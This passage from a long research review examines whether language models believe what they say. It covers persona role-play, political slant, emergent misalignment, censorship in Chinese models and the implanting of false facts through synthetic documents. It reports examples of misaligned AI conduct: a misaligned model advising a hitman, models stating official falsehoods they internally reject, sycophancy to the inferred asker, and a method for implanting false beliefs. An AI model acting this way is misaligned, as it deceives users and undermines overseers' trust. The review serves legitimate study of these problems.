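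Much of the altered text reads like the work of a different author. One push to the right produced an invented quotation from a Republican congressman, and another produced the byline of a conservative columnist. A question about the American Dream led to a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates when the model was pushed left and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* when it was pushed right. One would expect this if the direction represents a type of speaker. In terms of the mixture formula, the push puts more weight on one party's sources, and the model then writes what those sources would write and quotes the people they would quote.

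Tam's method of finding the direction also supports this reading, because the classifier learned to identify who wrote a tweet, not whether the tweet was true. When Tam split the direction into narrower features, five of the ten most heavily weighted responded almost entirely to one party's tweets, on themes such as voting rights. Another responded to angry language from both parties.

Tam instead interprets the direction as the model's representation of its user, but did not vary the user. The results also don't rule out that the model holds the view it expresses. The same push might change what the model treats as true about health insurance as well as whom it imitates. An experimenter could check by asking the model, before and after the push, to estimate how many people a policy would cover, or by applying a truth probe at both points. If the estimate stayed the same while the rhetoric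 changed, the direction would look much more like a representation of a speaker than of a belief.

### A left lean from training on truth

Political slant can also appear without any training on political text. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the main model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of facts, and then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually bigger for larger models.

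Fulay and colleagues looked for simple explanations for the left lean. Before training, they removed the political content, which made up at most about 2% of any dataset. They also trained a basic model that uses only short runs of words, to check whether true statements and left-leaning statements shared a style. Style could explain the lean with one dataset, a set of machine-written facts, but not with the other three.

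Another possible explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often accurate. If so, the gap should be widest on a topic like climate change, where many of the disputes are factual. In the truth-trained models, the gap was widest on labour unions, and right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

Later work points to the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. One built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models' word probabilities.

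The later study measured broad values, not left-right politics, but the same thing may have happened in the earlier study by Fulay and colleagues. All of their truth-trained reward models started from Pythia, which was trained on the left-leaning Pile. They did not train Pythia on a task unrelated to truth for comparison, so it is unclear whether training for truth added the lean or only revealed one Pythia already had.

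### Consistency across wordings

A model that supports free childcare in all 72 wordings cannot just be reacting to a particular phrase, and it meets part of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement for beliefs. Inconsistent answers don't rule out a view, however, because the model may not understand the format, as seems likely for some base models.

All 72 wordings leave the asker's identity unstated, though it can change the answers a great deal. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six commercial and open models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between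 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the person gave no identity, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. In a separate test, they usually described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. Part of the left lean in such surveys may therefore come from the models' guesses about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift could have occurred because the models treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican.

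A chatbot could therefore take the same position however a question is worded and still take the opposite one with a different user. Even an answer that never changed could come from a persona that always supports the same policies, rather than from a belief. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a model's ideology as a pattern in its answers and making no claim about hidden beliefs.

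Most statements in these surveys are about what governments should do, but the factual claims behind them are easier to test for belief. An experimenter could pose first as a progressive and then as a conservative, each time asking a model whether it supports free childcare and how many more parents would work if childcare were free. If its support changed but its forecast did not, the model would be adapting its recommendation to the user while relying on the same facts.

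## Models that speak as historical figures

Belief is easier to test with historical figures than with political personas, because many political opinions are neither true nor false. Charles Darwin's contemporaries thought that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, a claim that modern language models can identify as false. A model playing Darwin should say that the aether exists. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black) tested whether the model also starts to treat such claims as true.

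### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed (accepted falsehoods) and 120 on matching topics that the person would probably have rejected (rejected falsehoods). The existence of the aether is on Darwin's accepted list, and "the Sun orbits the Earth" is on his rejected list. Since every claim on both lists is false, a model that only tracked the truth should treat the two lists much alike.

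They created the personas in four ways:

- **System prompt:** instructions describe the person's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- **Examples in context:** the prompt contains up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without naming the person.
- **Persona finetuning:** the model trains on 300 answers that another model wrote in character.
- **Character training:** the model goes through a longer procedure from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, an open version of what AI companies do to shape their assistants' personalities.

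Character training starts with a constitution, a short list of first-person statements about the character. A second model answers prompts using the constitution, and the model in training is trained to favor those answers over its own ordinary ones. It then writes descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and is trained on those too. Maiya and colleagues used this method to make sarcastic and poetic assistants, among others, and found that they stayed in character under hostile prompts better than assistants given a character by a system prompt.

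The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers applied a truth probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, and adapted two behavioural tests from Slocum and colleagues. In both tests, they inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier statement. In the challenge test, they always responded to the claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

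### Speaking like Darwin

After persona finetuning, the models answered in character 98.4% of the time when asked for their name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in their life. They were much less committed to the character's beliefs.

| Training | Probe result | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
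| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is a comparison case with no historical persona. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

To compare models, the researchers put each one's probe scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

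Here s is the raw score of a claim, and m_false and m_true are the average raw scores of known false and known true statements. An average falsehood therefore has a calibrated score of 0, and an average truth has a score of 1. The lift is a claim's calibrated score after training minus its score before. Persona finetuning gave falsehoods the persona would have accepted a lift of 0.05, leaving them at 0.43. Claims that the persona would have accepted and that are true today scored 0.86.

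The +0.124 for character training is a slightly different quantity, the amount by which the accepted falsehoods rose more than the rejected ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, the figure is +0.201, and persona finetuning has no clear effect on the same measure. Character training changed the model more than persona finetuning, but the table does not show exactly how far it falls short of emergent misalignment.

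Across the 15 personas, finetuned models defended 64.9% of the period's true beliefs and only 14.2% of its false ones, so their modern knowledge apparently influenced which of the character's claims they would stand by. In an example from the researchers' summary, a finetuned Darwin asserts that the aether carries light. When challenged, it replies, "I confess I am no physicist", and withdraws the claim while staying in character. This could simply be good acting, since the instructions for Darwin describe a modest man who acknowledges uncertainty, but modesty would affect true claims as well.

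Some of the advantage of character training may come from what the training text covered. The 300 finetuning prompts were the same for every persona and included questions such as "What smell takes you back somewhere?", so the Darwin persona had little reason to discuss the aether. But the constitutions set out each character's worldview. The experiment does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of spelling out the beliefs.

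### Claims the persona would accept

Persona finetuning left the accepted falsehoods closer to false than to true, but it did not leave the model's internal state untouched. Taking on a persona generally lowered the raw probe scores of all kinds of statement, including true ones. The accepted falsehoods fell less than the rejected ones. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

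gap = change in accepted falsehoods − change in rejected falsehoods

At layer 56, the gap was +0.93 for persona finetuning, +0.86 for a system prompt, +0.56 for character training and +0.46 for 32 examples in context. These are raw probe scores, so they can't be compared with the figures on the 0-to-1 scale. The gap can be large even if no falsehood moves closer to the truth, because the rejected falsehoods can move further away.

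The model seems to represent what people in the persona's era believed separately from what is true. The researchers trained another classifier to tell falsehoods the era accepted from those it rejected, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction in the model's activations was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, which suggests that the truth probe wasn't simply detecting the era's beliefs.

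Only part of the gap comes from the particular persona. In a test at layer 30, facts about the right person produced a gap of +0.88, facts about other historical figures +0.67, and ordinary encyclopedia facts about +0.35. Any biographical material from the past may make Llama treat old beliefs as somewhat more plausible. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

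A conversation alone can shift a probe's scores much further. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a scripted exchange in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, a factuality probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while scores for answers about basic science hardly changed. In a script where two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A story clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

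Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play. If a probe's result reverses whenever the speaker changes, the probe may be measuring what the current character treats as true, but it is probably not measuring a lasting belief of the whole model. A rise in a probe score is therefore not enough to show that a model has stopped role-playing.

### Emergent misalignment

The insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues cite for the persona selection model are the original example of emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before the training. In one answer, it advised a user who was fed up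 with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or number sequences written by a model told to be evil has similar effects.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. They then tested it on false statements in 13 categories. The +0.28 in the table is the average increase for two of them, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The increase for false statements about topics such as capital cities was only 0.01.

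Calling Hitler a visionary leader is partly a value judgement, and a probe trained on plain facts may not handle it well. But denial of atrocities, which is a factual matter, rose by 0.29 when considered separately. It also rose by 0.23 in a version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained only on insecure code.

The behavioural figures are weaker evidence of belief than they look. The 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories, and the model also defended and reasoned from false statements about ordinary facts at high rates, even though the probe still scored those statements as false. A general tendency to defend any statement can't fully explain this, because the model defended only 35% of ordinary truths. But some defences were little more than repetition, as when one misaligned model was challenged on a claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was reasonable and harmless, and mostly restated it.

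Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona finetuning steers a model towards a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its worldview. The amount of training data does not explain the difference. Llama trained on 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace defended 3.3% of her era's false beliefs, whereas a misaligned model with the same amount of training defended 45.8% of its false claims.

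Several studies trace emergent misalignment to characters learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that can increase or reduce the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

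In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features. The documents that activated them most were often stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. A model may therefore learn a sinister character from its training text without adopting it.

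Given these findings, the +0.28 increase could have another explanation. If a probe partly follows the current speaker, as it seemed to in the chakra conversation, it might score a villain's claims as true when the model has settled into the villain's role. Emergent misalignment could then be a very persistent form of role-play. An experimenter could test this by having the misaligned model play an honest historian and checking whether the increase disappears.

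Another result makes it harder to equate misalignment with changed belief. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions. As the wrong mathematics answers became more absurd, the rate of misaligned answers elsewhere rose from 4% to over 60%.

They also taught the model single false facts about recent events. The more strongly a truth probe still favoured the real fact after training, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation of 0.96. For 11 of 12 facts, the model became less misaligned when the training data described a coherent world in which the fact was true than when the data contained instructions to assert the fact and never admit it was false. In these experiments, the model tended to be more misaligned when it asserted something it still represented as false.

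The two studies can both be right, because they tested different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the facts they had taught, while Sturgeon and colleagues trained their model on medical advice and tested claims about history and morality. Sturgeon and colleagues did not report whether their model believed the medical advice. If it recognised the advice as bad, it may have taken on a malicious character, as the persona selection model would predict, and with it other claims such a character might make.

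Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but that this apparent effect was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge and the cut-off, so the 6% for Llama should not be compared too closely with rates from other studies.

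### When the truth direction rotates

Training can rotate the direction in a model's activations that a truth probe relies on. Researchers measure the rotation by the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine was 0.82 after persona finetuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training.

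Rotation is a poor measure of belief, though Sturgeon and colleagues take the rotation under emergent misalignment as a hint that the model's worldview changed. Character training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did, yet it seems to have had less effect on what the model treats as true.

In practice, though, an old probe may misread a retrained model, so the researchers trained a new probe for each finetuned model. A new probe risks finding a different property from the one the original probe found. When they checked with the original probe and scale, the lift for denial of atrocities grew from 0.29 to 0.48, so that result does not depend on the new probe.

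The effect of character training held up less well. It shrank from +0.201 to about +0.04 with the original probe and scale, but rose to +0.39 with the original direction and the 0 and 1 points reset for the trained model. All three figures are positive, but their size depends heavily on the calibration. Character training also made models deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The new probes gave lower truth scores to truths that people of the era rejected, but the original probe did not confirm this.

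*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment does not rotate a related direction, the one for honesty. After training the same Llama model on risky financial advice, the researchers pushed its activations along an honesty direction taken from the original model. This raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4%. The improvement is compatible with some rotation, because at a cosine of 0.58, a push along the old direction still moves the activations 58% as far along the new one. Honesty and truth may also have separate directions.

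Because Sturgeon and colleagues have doubts about what the probes track, they use "belief" only as shorthand for their test results. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) supports this caution, finding that even irrelevant context can noticeably change a probe's output. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text, and on statements in chat format it worked well at layer 56 but no better than chance from layer 24 to layer 30. The +0.201 for character training at layer 56 is therefore probably more reliable than the +0.124 at layer 30.

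For role-play, the behavioural tests give the probe some support. Persona-finetuned models defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below the average and 27% of claims with scores one standard deviation above it. The misaligned model showed no such relationship within categories.

Even if the tests agreed, they would not show whether the model believes what it says. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* points out that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing someone who believes it. A model that played the part thoroughly enough would defend the aether and design experiments around it. The post suggests testing harmful claims, because a model might refuse to pretend to believe them.

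### From acted voices to slanted corpora

The results on persona finetuning suggest that a model can learn to speak in a voice without treating the speaker's claims as true. A chatbot took on the persona of Darwin 98.4% of the time but rarely defended the aether. Fluent prose in the style of a state news agency is therefore weak evidence that a model believes the agency. Character training, however, suggests that a model may sometimes come to believe the claims it is trained on, particularly if the text sets out a whole worldview.

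Training documents can also tie a claim to one speaker. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on about 20,000 machine-written documents saying that Qwen3 wrongly believes some claim, such as a false statement about the biochemistry of lipoic acid. The model then usually asserted the claim more often when the system prompt called it Qwen than when it called it Claude. The effect was smaller for dangerous claims, and weaker overall than the researchers had expected. State media do not label their own claims as false, so training on their text should be less likely to tie those claims to one speaker.

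A more basic difference from pretraining on slanted text is that Llama had already learned modern physics before it was asked to play Darwin, and its corpus presumably described the aether as a discarded theory. When challenged, it could therefore give a better answer. If a government's false account of a local event is nearly all that a corpus contains about it, the model may have no other account to give. The historical claims were also claims of fact, so the experiment reveals little about slant that works through praise or omission.

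Models trained only on old text would be a closer comparison. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on historical text, with a knowledge cut-off of 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained on English text published before 1930. The paper also notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it knows from after that date.

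Models like these learn outdated theories from their training text, not from a role added afterwards. Researchers could give them the same challenges and follow-up questions as the finetuned Darwin, using a probe trained only on facts known at the time. If the models defended the period's errors as firmly as its correct claims, that would be much better evidence that a one-sided corpus can produce something like belief.

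## Chinese models that know censored events and repeat the official account

Many Chinese chatbots have learned an account of censored events besides the official one, whereas a model pretrained only on old text may have learned only one account. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave accurate, detailed answers to all 32 questions it was asked in English on subjects that China censors, including Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed a protest movement in 1989. In Chinese, the same model refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship itself.

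GLM-Z1 withholds information in one language that it states in another. This is a larger gap than in Western chatbots, whose answers in two languages might differ only in emphasis. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also answers differently depending on the language. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

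### Ninety questions on censored topics

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues measured how much Chinese models know about censored topics but leave out of their answers (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). They wrote 90 questions on 12 topics, including Tiananmen, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Most of their experiments used two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

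The researchers scored the answers against over 1,500 facts, which they collected from responses by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and had a Google model check. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts mention candles and the picture of "Tank Man". Each tested model answered every question ten times, and an AI judge recorded which facts each answer stated or contradicted.

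In the table, a model has stated a fact "over ten answers" if more of its answers state the fact than contradict it. The last column gives the result of the most successful method for drawing out the facts.

| Model | Facts stated in one answer | Answers that contradict a fact | Refusals | Facts stated over ten answers | Same, with best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0% | 97.8% | not tested |
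| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 43.9% | 19.6% | 41.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% | 39.5% | 80.5% |

The default rates are higher than they would be for typical questions about China. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, favoring questions it answered falsely over ones it refused to answer.

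Newer models may also be giving false answers where older ones refused. Frank asked several generations of Qwen 16 questions in Chinese, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official talking points). Qwen3-8B refused four questions and averaged 4.83 on the rest. Two later Qwen3.5 models refused none and averaged 5.00. A test that counted only refusals would miss the slant in the newer models.

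### Recovering the missing facts

Casademunt and colleagues tried several ways to get more information out of the models. The most effective were changing the prompt format so it no longer resembled an ordinary chat, filling the prompt with truthful answers on other subjects, and training the models further on honest answers to unrelated questions. None of these methods supplied information about the censored topics, so the models must have already stored the facts they then produced.

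Some of the improvement had little to do with honesty, since adding unrelated conversations to the prompt also made answers more accurate, as did further training on ordinary instructions. The models seem to leave out facts mainly in the kind of short chats that their developers probably trained them on. Even without special treatment, Qwen3-32B stated 68.8% of the facts over ten ordinary answers.

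However, a model that states a fact may not treat it as true. One of the successful methods had the model write in the voice of another, unbiased AI system. The model might give a critical account of Tiananmen in that voice without believing it, as with the finetuned Darwin and the aether. The recovered facts show that the model has both accounts available, but another test is needed to find out which one it relies on.

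### Judging their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues therefore asked the models to judge their own earlier answers, using only those that were clearly truthful or clearly untruthful. In one version, they presented the answer as another model's work. In the other, they asked the model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements.

| Judge and method | Qwen3-32B's untruthful answers flagged | Its truthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B's untruthful answers flagged | Its truthful answers flagged |
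|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model, as another's work | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model, as its own work | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Truth probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

When its own false answers seemed to come from someone else, Qwen3-32B judged them almost as well as an uncensored model did. The smaller model did worse than chance when asked to confess to its false answers, but it flagged nearly all of the same answers when they seemed to come from another model. So a model's denial that it said anything false is poor evidence that it believes what it said.

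These verdicts could partly reflect the style of the answers. An answer that begins by praising the government's long-standing commitment to Uyghur culture sounds like propaganda, and a model might flag it for its tone even if it had not learned the facts. The study did not test answers that made the same false claims in neutral language.

The probes give some independent support. They were trained on pairs of identical statements, such as one that the blue whale is the largest mammal, with one copy after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. Because the statements in each pair were the same, the probes may have learned to detect when a model is following an instruction to say false things. But they also flagged many of the censored answers, which the models gave without any such instruction. On the same 90 questions, probes by Hollinsworth and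 colleagues separated clearly false answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every newer model except the smallest.

Other probe results look equally impressive but show much less. Frank trained probes to tell politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and they classified every training example correctly. Probes trained to tell food from technology did too, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because 48 examples are easy to separate using thousands of numbers. The political probes also worked fairly well on topics left out of their training, so the models do recognise sensitive subjects. But a model can recognise that a question is sensitive without knowing the answer or treating the question differently. Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, recognised sensitive subjects but almost never refused to discuss them.

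### A margin of 17.96

Another way to compare two accounts is to measure how probable a model finds each one. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, did this for 31 facts about Chinese politics, which the paper counts as eight topics. Each fact competes with false alternatives, or distractors, written in the style of the official narrative. The score is

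margin = log P(true statement) − log P(most probable distractor)

where the log-probability of a statement is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A positive margin means that the model finds the truth more probable than every distractor.

On Tiananmen, Qwen3-8B-Base had a margin of +17.96 for a statement that Sanchez classed as neutral and −17.56 for one classed as provocative. With natural logarithms, this means the model assigned the neutral truth about 63 million times the probability of its best distractor, and assigned a distractor about 42 million times the probability of the provocative truth. These ratios look so large because the ratios for each token multiply over a whole sentence. A sentence that is three times as probable as another at each of 16 tokens is about 43 million times as probable overall.

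The two statements also make different claims. The neutral one is that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989. The provocative one is that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre and removes references to it. Because the test never presented the same claim in both tones, the results don't show that the model accepts a fact in calm language and rejects it in angry language. A fairer test would keep the claim fixed and change only the tone.

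Across the 31 facts, the model preferred the truth for 8 of 9 neutral statements, 2 of 9 pointed ones, 3 of 8 accusatory ones and 1 of 5 provocative ones. The accusatory statement about Tiananmen had a margin of +12.22 in favor of the truth, so tone alone cannot explain the results. Sentence length may also matter, as it did in the arithmetic experiments.

Sanchez attributes the negative margins to post-training, but Qwen3-8B-Base is a base model. Its preferences must come from the wording of the sentences or from pretraining, where Alibaba could have included material meant to shape political answers.

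Sanchez also trained a small add-on to correct the margins on 15 of the facts. Models with the add-on then preferred the truth on 11% to 39% of the other 16, depending on the model's size and the design. The paper compares this with 6.5% without the add-on, but also reports that the unmodified 8B model preferred the truth on 45% of all 31 facts. The two baselines are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much the add-on helped.

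### Do models favour their home countries?

A chatbot that repeats its government's account of history might also favour its country's leader. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) asked DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and a model from the French company Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it rated France's Emmanuel Macron higher still. Of the places it rated, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral's model didn't rate Macron higher than the others did.

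The researchers then tested whether a favourable attitude makes a model accept misinformation. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard a leader, on the same five-point scale, and asked how far they agreed with misleading statements, one flattering and one hostile for each leader. For Xi, the flattering statement was that Vladimir Putin knelt before him in Moscow, and the hostile one was that Xi was under house arrest during a coup.

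Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods when told to regard the leader more favourably. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods changed much less, and DeepSeek's barely changed for those about Xi and Macron. Chang and colleagues suggest that safety training blocks attacks on people more effectively than it blocks praise, which would make flattering propaganda easier to spread through chatbots.

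The experiment used one statement of each kind per leader, so the difference could also come from the particular claims. The researchers also assigned the model its attitude, so a model that agreed with praise of Xi may have been playing an admirer. Because the experiment measured whether models agreed with claims when asked, it doesn't show how often they would spread such claims on their own or whether they represent them as true.

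### Suppression, missing knowledge and absorbed slant

At least three causes could make a Chinese chatbot give the official account, and each should leave different traces. Developers may use post-training to suppress what it has learned, so that it withholds the facts or replaces them. They may remove the facts from its training data, so that it never learns them. Or it may absorb a slant from web text that the state has already shaped, as Western models seem to have done.

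| Cause | In the base model | With methods for drawing out facts | When judging the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression by post-training | The facts appear | The facts return | The model rejects it |
| Filtered training data | The facts are missing | The model still cannot supply them | The model cannot tell |
| State-shaped web text | Both accounts appear, with a lean | The balance depends on the prompt | The model may accept or reject it |

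The results from Casademunt and colleagues fit suppression best. Filtering the training data cannot explain why a model omits a fact it can state, though it might explain some of the 26.8% of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did not supply even with the best method. A filter on a company's website cannot explain the results for the two Qwen3 models either, because the researchers ran the models themselves. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also distinguishes such filters from a model's weights in discussing DeepSeek-R1, where both can restrict answers.

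Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, looked for the cause by comparing four Chinese models with five others on 145 political questions. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. Refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and foreign models than between Chinese and English questions put to the same model. This suggests that the Chinese-language web is not the main cause, because if it were, the question's language should matter more than the model's origin. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just more cautious or less capable in general.

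China's regulations give developers a motive to censor their models. Since August 2023, companies have had to uphold "core socialist values" in their systems and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused least often of the Chinese models, though its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

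The regulations cover training data as well as answers, so they can't be used to tell whether a model is suppressing what it knows or had the information filtered out of its training data. In 2025, the authorities reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted stricter rules for collecting web pages. When one Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist, it may have been hiding what it knew, or it may not have known who he was.

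*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) gives more direct evidence about post-training. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a reference model to copy a chat model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. For Qwen2.5, the difference on politically sensitive Chinese topics was more than four standard deviations above its usual level. For a DeepSeek model, it was much smaller, at 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations. A base and a chat version of Llama 2 showed no such difference. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training but say their method cannot show whether anyone intended it.

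DeepSeek's written reasoning hints that the model's slant is intentional. When Chang and colleagues asked it to rate Xi, it wrote in its reasoning that it must acknowledge his role in China's development while "avoiding commentary on domestic policies", then declared support for his leadership in its answer. Such reasoning may not reliably show how a model reaches its answer, but it reads more like a rule about what to say than an opinion absorbed from news articles.

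Evidence from models derived from Chinese ones is less useful for identifying the cause. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on the first one's outputs, said there was evidence that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The second model could have learned this in its own pretraining. A version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Meta's Llama gave far fewer false answers than the original, and Casademunt and colleagues suspect a similar reason.

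Together, these studies are strong evidence that a model can assert one thing while holding, and in some tests relying on, information that contradicts it. They do not show that slanted pretraining alone can cause this. Developers with a legal reason to restrict answers had post-trained nearly all the models, and post-training can reward a model for giving an account it would otherwise reject. Next-word training on state media does not reward concealment in this way, and might instead leave a model with two competing accounts or lead it to believe the official one.

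The exception is Sanchez's base model, which leaned towards the truth on some facts and towards distractors on others, but nobody asked it to judge those distractors or use them in another task. Running the 90 questions on the base versions of the Qwen models would help show which stage of training is responsible. If the base models readily gave the facts and the chat versions did not, post-training would be the likely cause. If the base models already gave the official account but judged it false when it appeared elsewhere, that would be evidence that pretraining alone can make a model repeat claims it judges false.

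## False facts implanted by training on synthetic documents

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers generate thousands of documents that assume a false claim is true, then continue training a model on them. The model only learns to predict the next word of each document, as in pretraining, but it often goes on to use the claim in other tasks and defend it in arguments. Slocum and colleagues have tested this most thoroughly, and their results are the main evidence against a sharp distinction between repeating a claim and believing it.

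### How the method works

The researchers start with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true. One such claim is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The description of that world includes an invented economist, an analysis of 14 million trades and a brain-scanning study.

A language model turns this description into a corpus. It lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises the documents. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 per claim to generate.

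The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict all of this text except the tag. In most experiments, they implant one claim per model.

They compared this method with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that asserted the claim as convincingly as possible, and used the most effective one. Mechanistic editing directly overwrote the link between two concepts in the model's weights, such as cakes and an oven temperature. Edited models often learned one aspect of a claim without its consequences, and did poorly on most tests.

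### Plausible and implausible claims

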